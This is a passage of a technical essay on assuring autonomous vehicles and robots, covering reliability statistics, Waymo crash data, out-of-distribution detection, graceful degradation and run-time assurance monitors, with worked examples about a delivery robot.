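*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But in the last row, the assessor was almost as confident before the test as afterwards, so the 20 million miles contributed very little. In the first row, the method requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million because it uses the worst case for everything the assessor left open. Conservative Bayesian inference is a sound way to combine evidence, but for very low failure rates the result depends mostly on whatever justified the prior, such as the assessor's reasons for being 90 per cent sure that a new vehicle is ten times safer than a human driver.

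The test record can also be less informative than it looks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a vehicle's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, even a cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The type is sometimes hard to establish, because when the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

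Tests may also not be independent, for instance if a robot makes the same easy trip a thousand times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this and finds, surprisingly, that some failures can let confidence in a bound grow towards certainty. This is probably because scattered failures suggest that the tests are not just repeating one another, whereas an unbroken run of successes could still come from repetition.

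### What large fleets have shown

Another way to get more evidence is to drive more miles. In 2016, the largest figure Kalra and Paddock could cite was the 1.3 million autonomous miles driven by Google's project. By the end of June 2026, the project's successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, carrying paying passengers in five American metropolitan areas.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. It sets the company's crash reports against police data on human drivers for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with serious injury and with airbag deployment. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with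 other vehicles at junctions.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to the whole 271.3 million miles. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly nine, which is still far below 58.

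The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint covering every company that reports driverless crashes to the regulator, compares only the mix of crash types, so it can't show whether crashes are rarer.

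This is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do where they operate, but the evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and at the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Waymo also gathered most of its evidence while carrying the public, so it couldn't have given that evidence to a regulator deciding whether to allow the service to begin.

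The conditions are narrower than driving in general. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts for where its vehicles drive within each city but lacks the data to adjust for time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night. According to analysts quoted by Quartz (2026), the vehicles use only urban roads that have already been mapped.

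Location alone makes a large difference. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix benchmark. Waymo's reduction relative to the human benchmark is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. A city with snow could plausibly fall well outside this range, in either direction.

### The operational profile

Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, points out that crash rates can be compared only if the test miles come from "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles. Somebody on a mailing list for safety engineers had calculated from Kalra and Paddock's graph that a million miles would be enough for the comparison, but had left out this condition.

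Every bound from past operation similarly requires future use to follow the same *operational profile* as the test. The profile is how often each kind of situation arises in actual use. For the reactor, the company had a simulator that everyone agreed would produce emergencies in realistic proportions. Ashmore suggests that testers who are unsure of the profile could test against several. This is good advice when they are unsure how common the known situations are.

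A profile can change even if the system never leaves its specification. For example, the delivery robot's owners might sell it to a town that gets hail every month instead of once in five years. Every trip would still be within the operational design domain, but the robot's old record would provide almost no evidence about hail, the main new risk.

Outside the specified conditions the problem is worse, as a simple formula shows. Let *e* be the share of operation that falls outside the tested conditions, *p*ᵢₙ the failure probability inside them and *p*ₒᵤₜ the failure probability outside. The overall failure probability is

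*p* = (1 − *e*)*p*ᵢₙ + *e* *p*ₒᵤₜ.

Suppose *p*ᵢₙ = 10⁻⁸, *p*ₒᵤₜ = 10⁻² and *e* = 10⁻⁴, so that the system meets something untested on one trip in 10,000 and fails on one in a hundred of those trips. The first term is about 10⁻⁸ and the second is 10⁻⁶, which gives a total of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. About 99 per cent of failures therefore happen on the one trip in 10,000 that involves something untested.

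An operator might have run this system on 300 million trips in the tested conditions and correctly concluded that *p*ᵢₙ is at most 10⁻⁸. The true overall failure rate would be about a hundred times higher. More tests of the same kind would help little, because even reducing *p*ᵢₙ to zero would prevent only 1 per cent of failures. Halving either *e* or *p*ₒᵤₜ would prevent almost half of them.

The numbers in this example are invented, and different ones can change the conclusion. If untested conditions came up on only one trip in 100 million, or if the system handled them nearly as well as familiar ones, the second term would hardly matter. The second term also shouldn't be added if the test trips included untypical conditions as often as future trips will, because the 3/*n* bound then already covers both terms. A fleet in ordinary service comes closer to this than a planned test does, because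 it runs in whatever weather occurs. But the bound then has to be calculated from all the trips together, and it holds only while *e* stays the same. If a wet winter raised *e* from one trip in 10,000 to one in 100, the failure rate in the example would rise about a hundredfold without any change to the robot.

A short record is weak evidence even when the operational profile stays the same. If Ingenuity had flown over the same kind of ground throughout, its 71 safe landings would have ruled out only a failure probability above about 4 per cent per landing.

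### Estimating how often something new turns up

Operators can partly estimate *e* from their own records. Alan Turing devised a method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. To use the *Good–Turing estimate*, an operator sorts past encounters into types and counts the types that have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next encounter will be of a type never seen before is approximately

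number of types seen once ÷ total number of encounters.

If any one encounter in the log had happened last, it would have been new at the time only when no other encounter was of the same type. The share of encounters whose type appears only once in the log is therefore a reasonable guess for the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type.

Suppose a company's delivery robots have logged 100,000 encounters, and 50 types of encounter have occurred only once, including a burst water main, a loose horse and a film crew. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 50/100,000, or 0.05 per cent. If a delivery involves 20 encounters, about one delivery in a hundred will include a new type.

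This estimate can show an operator that surprises are still common after years of service. It depends on how finely people sort the encounters. If they file the burst main under "water on the pavement", it may no longer count as a type seen once, and the estimate falls even though conditions on the street are the same. Somebody also has to notice that an encounter was unusual, and a robot carrying insulin would probably log the trip as ordinary. Like the other calculations, the estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same profile as past ones, so it doesn't carry over to a new town.

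The Good–Turing estimate also leaves *p*ₒᵤₜ unknown. Two robots with identical logs would get the same 0.05 per cent, even if one stops and calls an operator whenever it is unsure and the other keeps driving. The operator can conclude only that failures in new types of situation should affect between 0 and 0.05 per cent of encounters. At 20 encounters per delivery, the upper figure is one failure in every hundred deliveries, which might be tolerable if the failures only delayed parcels but not if they injured pedestrians.

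## Recognising that the specified conditions have been left

A delivery robot can stop in a flooded street and call an operator only if its software detects a problem. Most fallback behaviour depends on such detection. According to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025), a vehicle that can no longer meet the requirements derived from its operational design domain must switch to a fallback, such as restricted driving or a minimal risk condition. A vehicle that doesn't detect that it has reached this point keeps driving normally, however good its fallback is.

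### What there is to detect

The system may have to detect a condition outside its domain, a task outside its mission, or a mistake in its own model of either.

A task outside the mission is sometimes the easiest departure to detect, because tasks usually arrive through a known channel. The delivery robot's sensors can't distinguish insulin from any other parcel, so the check has to happen when the order is placed. The dispatcher's order form could require a description of the contents and reject medicine. Similarly, the Patriot missile system could have sounded an alarm after a few hours of continuous running.

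A mistaken model is harder to detect. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating envelope, meaning the conditions it can handle, from a system whose model misrepresents that envelope. Suppose the robot's owners add a limit of three centimetres of standing water to its specification. If the robot measures 20 centimetres, its model correctly shows that it has reached the edge of its envelope, and it can solve the problem by turning back. But if its tyres have worn smooth, it may skid in one centimetre of water, even though every reading is within limits. The limit is then wrong, and the problem will recur on wet streets until somebody changes the tyres or the limit.

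Leahy and colleagues point out that neither of the usual tools, run-time monitoring and novelty detection, was designed to make this distinction. It mattered for the Hakuto-R lander, whose software detected that its two altitude figures disagreed but used the wrong one.

### Crossing the boundary

The York guidance treats recognition of the boundary as something engineers must demonstrate. Hawkins and colleagues start from a model with four states:

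| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating autonomously** | Normal operation | Higher risk, and should be brief |
| **Not operating autonomously** | Safe if the handover worked | Safe if the handover worked |

Engineers examine how each possible move between these states could be unsafe. A system should never start operating autonomously when it is already outside its domain, so if that happens, detection or processing has failed. The guidance gives the example of a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. On a seaway of varying width, control passes back and forth between the ship and its crew. The ship may keep control when the channel is too narrow, or hand over control in a wide channel when the crew isn't ready.

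The top right-hand state covers two very different situations. A ship may have detected the narrow channel and be steering for wider water, or it may have detected nothing. Hawkins and colleagues deal with this by analysing recognition separately, in four cases: the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters. In each case, engineers look for three kinds of error:

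- **Timing:** the system recognises the boundary too early or too late. The robot might detect deep water only when its wheels are in it.
- **Accuracy:** the system recognises a boundary that isn't there, or misses one that is. A wet, shiny pavement might look like a flood.
- **Hysteresis:** the system holds on to its last verdict for too long or not long enough. The robot might refuse to use a street that dried out hours ago.

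If the robot changes its judgement of whether it is inside its domain too quickly, the result is what the guidance calls flip-flopping. For example, if ripples move the water level up and down around three centimetres, the robot could leave and re-enter its domain several times a second. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the robot counts as outside at three centimetres and as inside again only below two. The guidance also suggests a minimum time for which the robot counts as outside, and a bias towards recognising the boundary early.

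Testing can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to use simulation and analysis as well.

### Range checks and proxies

The simplest detector compares measured conditions with stated limits. Engineers can verify such a check fully, and anyone can understand why it raised an alarm. The check works only for conditions that somebody has listed and the system can measure.

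When a system cannot measure a condition directly, engineers may use a proxy. In an example from the York guidance, a car's domain has a maximum intensity of rainfall. The car has a rain sensor for its automatic wipers, and it treats the point at which they switch to rapid as the edge of its domain. Hawkins and colleagues consider this acceptable because the wipers reach that setting in lighter rain than the domain's limit. The car will therefore stop driving autonomously in some rain it could have handled. The argument also depends on the wiper threshold not changing. If a supplier later raised the threshold to reduce wear on the wipers, the car could keep driving autonomously in rain beyond its limit, and the engineer who made the change might not know that the driving software used the setting.

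Checking each condition against its own minimum and maximum can also fail to show that a system is outside its specified conditions. The guidance describes an image recognition system that can look for tumours only in patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because of the data available to train it. A check for ages between 40 and 85 would wrongly accept a patient of 50. The limit on one condition may also depend on others. For example, a vehicle may be able to drive through thin fog, but only by day and below a certain speed.

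Engineers can derive some of these limits from data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns a readable description of the conditions in which an object detector works reliably. This description can then serve as a monitor. An earlier method by Dantuluri and Pisu, in *Safety Diagnostics and Degraded Operational Modes for Off-road Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles*, predicts failure from snow and obstacles together. The evidence for it is thin because they ran only two simulated drives, one in clear weather and one in snow.

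### Checks against a physical model

A system can also predict what should happen next and compare that with what happens. Leahy and colleagues mention a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required. The delivery robot's stopping-distance proof is based on braking of at least 2 metres per second squared. If the robot brakes from 1.5 metres per second, it should slow to 0.5 or less within half a second. On wet leaves, where it manages only 0.5 metres per second squared, it will still be moving at 1.25. The robot can easily detect this difference without a sensor that recognises leaves.

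This kind of check covers many causes that nobody listed, because ice, oil, leaves and worn tyres all show up as weak braking. But the robot detects poor grip only once it has started to brake, which may be too late. The check also doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from the pavement, the tyres, the speed sensor or the model itself.

### Detectors for learned components

Engineers have no simple physical model for checking a neural network that interprets camera images, so they look for inputs that differ from its training data, a method called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from checking that the system is in its operational design domain and from detecting that the network itself is likely to be wrong. These three checks can give different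 results, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one.

They tested a monitor of each type on a small network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The first monitor was a range check on the aircraft's position and attitude. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied it is), and rejected images with extreme values compared with the training set. The third recorded the ranges of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejected anything outside them. On 2,212 synthetic test images of runways the network had never seen, it was wrong 20.2 per cent of the time. The last column below follows from the published figures:

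| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected (% of all images) | Right outputs rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting 41 per cent at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that the monitors let through.

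This comparison is a little unfair to the first two monitors, which are meant to reject unsuitable images even if the network gets them right. The monitor based on image statistics did much better at catching errors when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images, and this monitor caught nearly all of those errors, while the internal check caught little more than a quarter. But it also rejected most of the images that the network had read correctly, and let through only about one image in twenty. With a moderate frosted blur, it caught less than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

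Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many detectors measure either how uncertain a classifier is about its label or how far an image's features (the classifier's internal description of it) lie from those of the training images, but neither is the same as the image being new. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on those features scored 0.537 on AUROC, a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

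In larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful features improved detection of new kinds of image by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the features that worked best for one kind made detection worse for others, so engineers would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

Arguably, safety only requires a system to detect when it is about to make a mistake, not to detect novelty as such. Dario and colleagues take roughly this view, and judge monitors of a network's internal values by the errors they catch. This seems the more useful standard, but the detector in the dog example still fails it, because a classifier that labels a dog as a cat has made a mistake and its features give little sign of it.

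The same problem arises with the actions of robots that follow written instructions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. At each moment, a second, much smaller network uses the controlling network's internal values to estimate the risk that the task will fail. Engineers set the alarm threshold using earlier runs, which works only if later runs resemble them. Rajaprakash and colleagues therefore added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, both to train the risk estimator and to set the threshold. They then tested the method on a real arm with new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

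The detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. With one control network, the added runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With another network, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure. These scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. F1 also gives no credit for correctly raising no alarm on a successful run, which favours a detector that always predicts failure. Even so, the first result means that the detector still predicted failure poorly in changed conditions, despite the improvement.

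Odd movements are not a dependable warning either, because some control networks choose very different actions from one moment to the next, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that presents a failure monitor called Sentinel.

### Limits on detecting arbitrary novelty

Detectors will probably improve, but no method can learn to detect every kind of novelty from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls detection learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest achievable level in every situation in a given set as training examples accumulate. The paper proves that this is impossible in general when familiar and new inputs can overlap. The robot's insulin and parcel runs are an extreme case because they overlap completely.

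*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that having no overlap between the two kinds of input does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the number of examples needed can vary without limit from one situation to another. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries. If a robot has seen pavements with brightness readings of 40, 42 and 45, a reading of 43 could come from an ordinary pavement it hasn't met yet or from something new.

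If engineers also know that new inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the detector can accept anything within τ of a known example and reject the rest. It will never accept a new input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as it sees more examples. With τ = 2, it would accept the reading of 43 and reject 50 until it had seen an ordinary pavement with a reading within 2 of 50.

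These theorems still allow many useful detectors, because they concern guarantees over large sets of possible situations, and a robot may work in only one town. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the new images differ clearly from the old ones in content and style, but they conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere. Someone therefore has to justify a value for τ, or some other assumption about new inputs, before the system encounters them.

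### When almost every alarm is false

Even a very good detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose a detector raises the alarm in 99 per cent of moments when the delivery robot is outside its domain, and in only 1 per cent of moments when it is inside. The robot is outside for one moment in 10,000. In a million moments:

- The robot is outside for 100, and the detector raises 99 true alarms.
- The robot is inside for 999,900, and the detector raises 9,999 false alarms.
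- The share of alarms that are true is 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

False alarms severely reduce availability. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate checks conditions every second and its results are independent, a ten-minute delivery will include six false alarms on average. The chance of having none is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 400. A robot that stopped for every alarm would be of little use, and an operator who answered 99 false calls for each real one would probably start to ignore them. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a motorway.

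Waiting for several alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if verdicts were independent. Verdicts a second apart are far from independent, because a reflection that looks like a flood now will still look like one a second later. With independent verdicts, requiring two alarms would make about half of them true, and requiring three would make 99 per cent true while the robot still detected 97 per cent of real departures. Waiting also delays the response to a real flood. Combining different kinds of sensor is more promising, since a reflection is unlikely to produce false readings in both a camera and a depth probe at once.

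Engineers can instead raise the threshold until false alarms are tolerable. For half of the alarms to be true in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A higher threshold usually makes the detector miss more real departures, and these may be the subtle ones.

### Working to a narrower domain

Because detection is late and inexact, designers often make a system keep to tighter limits than it can actually handle. The York guidance gives the example of a drone that can fly in steady winds below 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts of up to 20, but whose software applies a single limit of 12. Hawkins and colleagues call this working to a smaller domain, so that the system detects the tighter limit before it crosses the real one.

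A designer can estimate the margin from the sensor's error and its delay:

margin = largest sensor error + fastest rate of change × time to detect.

Suppose the drone's wind sensor is accurate to within 1 kilometre per hour, the wind can rise by 1 kilometre per hour each second, and detection takes two seconds. The margin is then 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 kilometres per hour, which would justify a limit of 12 kilometres per hour, though these inputs are invented. Sensors also drift as they age, so a margin that was big enough at first may later be too small.

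The margin reduces availability too. If the wind is between 12 and 15 kilometres per hour for a tenth of the year, the drone can't fly for that tenth. But the operator can predict this loss from a weather forecast and plan around it, which nobody can do with random false alarms. This is a good reason to prefer a conservative limit on something measurable to a sensitive detector for anything unusual. The limit offers no protection against conditions that wind speed doesn't reflect, such as a flock of birds.

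### Behaviour that needs no detection

An autonomous system can sometimes behave usefully in unforeseen conditions without recognising that they are unforeseen. Leahy and colleagues note that autonomous systems may include planners that work out actions as they go. Suppose the delivery robot calculates every second the quickest route from where it is, over surfaces that currently look passable. If a burst main, a film crew or a fallen tree blocks a street, the robot leaves that street out of its route and goes round. Its software doesn't have to establish what blocked the street or whether the specification covered it.

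The robot's speed can work in the same way. If the robot always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see is clear, fog, dusk and a dirty lens all slow it down. With the braking figures used earlier, a clear view of 0.86 metres allows 1.5 metres per second, and a clear view of 0.4 metres allows about 0.93 metres per second. No monitor has to raise an alarm, so there are no false alarms.

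This approach is probably underrated as a source of dependability, but it needs accurate information about current conditions. Ingenuity's last landing probably failed because it misestimated its velocity. If brown water looks like solid pavement in the delivery robot's camera images, the planner will send the robot straight in. The planner also optimises only for the goals it has been given. If it minimises travel time, it would take insulin on an 80-minute detour on a hot day, and the route would not look unusual.

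## Graceful degradation and recovery

Once a robot has detected a flood, it can stop, or it may be able to give up part of its task and carry on with the rest. *Graceful degradation* means giving up functions or performance in a controlled order, so that the most important ones last longest. *Recovery* means regaining lost function after a disturbance, fully or in part.

If the delivery robot's battery runs low on a cold evening, the robot might first switch off its customer greeting screen, then lower its top speed, and finally stop delivering parcels and return to the depot. Its obstacle detector would keep full power to the end. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) describes the same pattern: a system sheds non-critical features and preserves critical ones, so it loses some functionality when a component fails but does not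 fail as a whole.

### Degrading, stopping and performing badly

Engineers have other terms for what may happen after a fault, such as the failure of one of the robot's cameras. A *fail-safe* robot stops at once, giving up its whole task to avoid harm. A *fail-operational* robot switches to its second camera and still delivers on time. A robot that degrades gracefully might halve its speed, because with one camera it sees obstacles only half as far away. A robot that keeps its speed and hits more bollards also performs worse, but it isn't degrading gracefully, because nobody chose what it would lose.

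The terms "graceful degradation" and "fail-operational" overlap in practice. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) treats graceful degradation as one way to make a car fail-operational, by stopping less important applications to keep more important ones running. If a steering computer fails and its software moves to the computer that ran the entertainment system, the steering is fail-operational but the car as a whole has degraded. This saves the cost of a dedicated spare. However, only one of the earlier graceful degradation methods the paper reviews accounts for reliability. The rest can show how a car would degrade, but not how likely it is to keep working afterward.

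Fault tolerance also depends on a failure model, usually a limit on how many parts fail at once. *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) points out that real failures sometimes exceed this limit, which can make the system completely unavailable. It proposes graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance in these cases. The Ariane 5 inquiry suggested that the reference units should have kept sending their best estimates of attitude, which amounts to graceful degradation.

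### Weaker specifications, written in advance

For a system to degrade in a controlled order, someone has to specify that order. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) does this with a *relaxation lattice*, a partially ordered collection of specifications. Each specification corresponds to a set of constraints, and a stronger set allows fewer behaviours. While a program can satisfy the strongest set, it follows its preferred specification. If changes in the environment force it to a weaker set, it may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated". For example, a program that normally takes the oldest item from a queue might take the oldest *unlocked* item when another program has locked the first one.

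Suppose the delivery robot has three constraints: arrive within an hour (*T*), keep to pavements and crossings (*P*), and keep the parcel dry (*D*). If *S*(*C*) is the set of behaviours that satisfy every constraint in *C*, then

*C* ⊆ *C*′ implies *S*(*C*′) ⊆ *S*(*C*).

The preferred specification is *S*({*T*, *P*, *D*}), and dropping a constraint from it can only add permitted behaviours. Dropping *T* permits the 80-minute detour round the flood, and dropping *D* permits the soaked parcel. Neither of these weaker specifications permits everything the other does, so the lattice does not determine whether a parcel should be late or wet. Most customers would prefer books to arrive late rather than wet, but it could be reasonable to let a hot meal in a waterproof tub get wet so that it arrives on time.

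The lattice also grows quickly. Three constraints have 2³ = 8 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, so designers have to choose a few to support. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* describes how to build software for one such subset. The designer picks part of the specification, for instance the critical requirements, and an algorithm adds behaviours to the program that satisfy only that part. The algorithm then combines the resulting program with the original.

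Writing weaker specifications in advance settles part of the question of what service is acceptable before anything goes wrong. If the robot's specification already permits late delivery when no route takes less than an hour, the 80-minute detour is correct service under the weaker specification, and nobody has to debate it afterwards. The permission applies whether a burst main or a film crew blocks the road, so it covers causes that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't cover unforeseen losses from the delay, such as insulin getting warm.

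*Gracefully Degrading Gathering in Dynamic Rings* (2018) applies graceful degradation to a group of robots that must coordinate while the connections in their surroundings keep changing. Its algorithm solves the full problem when connectivity is good enough, and still guarantees a weaker variant when it is worse. Each guarantee is mathematical, but holds only if the connectivity meets the assumptions behind it.

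### Degradation as a slope

Shaw (2024), in *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, pictures a system's condition as an island. Ideal performance is at the peak, performance falls towards the shore, and everything under water is failure. The traditional model has only two states, working and broken, and Shaw adds a degraded state between them. She finds even this too simple, because performance can decline gradually and people tolerate different amounts of decline in different settings.

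If dirt slowly builds up on the delivery robot's lens, there is no obvious moment at which the lens becomes degraded. An hour's delay may be easily acceptable for a book but unacceptable for a patient's insulin. Shaw is right that the same loss can matter more in one context than in another, and a fixed lattice will often miss this unless context is one of its conditions.

Her objection is less damaging to discrete modes as an engineering tool. Engineers can verify a robot that drives at either 1.5 or 0.75 metres per second more easily than one that adjusts its speed continuously to the dirt on its lens. They can also divide continuous degradation into discrete levels, as long as they remember that the boundaries are partly arbitrary. A compromise is to score each combination of surviving functions by its usefulness, which the automotive paper mentions as an alternative to listing every constraint.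 However, someone has to choose the scores, and this won't have been done for an unforeseen mission.

### A ladder of modes

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a ladder of four modes for an autonomous parcel van and tested it in a laboratory and on a test track:

| Mode | Who controls the van |
|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The driving software |
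| Limited autonomous driving | The driving software, with help and supervision from a remote operator |
| Remote manual driving | The remote operator |
| Emergency stop | Nobody, because the van stands still |

An onboard monitor calculates a safe zone from the van's speed and steering, then checks it for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also checks whether the camera's images are sharp, since leaves on the lens or poor light can blur them. If either check fails, the van changes mode. The modes between normal driving and a full stop are useful because the van often does not need to stop. On a narrow street, for instance, it may be unable to pass a rubbish bin while keeping the required clearance, although a person could see that it would fit.

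Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote the switching logic as a small state machine, which a model checker can verify exhaustively. The claim that the van stays safe during handovers of control assumes negligible delay between the van and the operator, and between the sensors and the driving software. If the radio link fails, as may well happen during a storm or a flood, both modes that need an operator become unavailable and the van can only drive itself or stop.

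Handing over to a person can also take too long. Hawkins and colleagues report that a human driver has needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering after taking control, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 490 metres. People who rarely take over lose practice, and they usually have to take over when driving is difficult. An operator who misunderstands what the system is doing may also override safe behaviour. So a mode with a human in charge isn't always safer than the mode it replaces.

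### The minimal risk condition

The last fallback in most degradation schemes is the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The definition requires only that the risk be reduced, and the remaining risk differs greatly depending on whether the car stops in a car park, on a hard shoulder or in the middle lane of a motorway.

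Hawkins and colleagues use the broader term *minimum risk strategy* for how a system should respond when it leaves its operational domain model. The best response is often to return to that domain. If an autonomous submersible sinks below its permitted depth, it should rise. But a car can't change extreme weather, and a drone blown out to sea by the wind may have only water to land on. For these systems, the strategy may have to be a set of behaviours instead of a single stopped state. An underwater vehicle must also avoid endangering ships and people while protecting itself.

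To choose a strategy, engineers first describe what they expect to find outside the domain model and analyse which situations there could be hazardous. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers can analyse only what they can imagine, but add that conditions outside the boundary are often not very different from those inside. The engineers must then justify the strategy and verify that the system carries it out.

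They also have to record whose risk they are reducing. The occupants of an autonomous car and other road users bear the risk, but the engineers who design the car judge whether it is acceptable. For the delivery robot, pedestrians are the obvious people to consider. A strategy that reduced only their risk would park the robot on high ground with the patient's insulin locked inside. One that also reduced the patient's risk might have the robot report its position and unlock the box for a courier. This second strategy is hardly more complicated, but whoever chooses the strategy has to consider the patient.

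### Run-time assurance

A complex controller, such as a neural network, can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. *Run-time assurance* limits the resulting harm without the need to verify the whole network. The network normally controls the system while a simple, verified monitor checks the system's state. If the network is about to cause harm, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup.

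Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Engineers first work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The monitor lets the network act for one more step only if every state the system could reach during that step is inside this region.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards the edge of the flood, and its backup controller simply brakes. The backup takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows the robot at 2 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping-distance proof. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the network could accelerate by up to 1 metre per second squared in the meantime:

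- Before the next check, the robot can travel 1.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.155 metres and reach 1.6 metres per second.
- From that speed, the backup needs 1.6 × 0.2 + 1.6² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.96 metres to stop.
- The monitor must switch once the water is less than 0.155 + 0.96 = 1.115 metres away.

This guarantee holds whatever the network does, even in untested conditions. It doesn't depend on detecting novelty, so it avoids many of the false alarms that make novelty detectors impractical. It is probably the best protection available for a controller that can't be verified.

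The guarantee still depends on an accurate physical model. On wet leaves, where the robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the switch at 1.115 metres comes too late and the robot enters the water at about 1.2 metres per second. The monitor also needs accurate information about where the water begins.

The same principle works when a person is the complex controller. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

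A backup must keep the system safe until help arrives or conditions improve. A pavement robot can brake and wait all night, but a drone can circle only while its battery lasts. The drone's recoverable region therefore includes only states with enough charge to reach a landing place, and it shrinks as the battery drains. A lunar lander near the surface may have no alternative to landing. Hakuto-R's slow, seemingly cautious descent used up its fuel.

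Run-time assurance also protects only the properties that engineers have written into it, so the backup can keep the robot out of the water but won't deliver the insulin to the patient.

### Relaxing requirements and restoring them

The fallbacks described so far are fixed in advance. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) instead lets a system calculate how far to relax a requirement, and restores the requirement when conditions improve. Chu and Garlan tested this method on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a seabed pipeline, subject to murky water and thruster failures.

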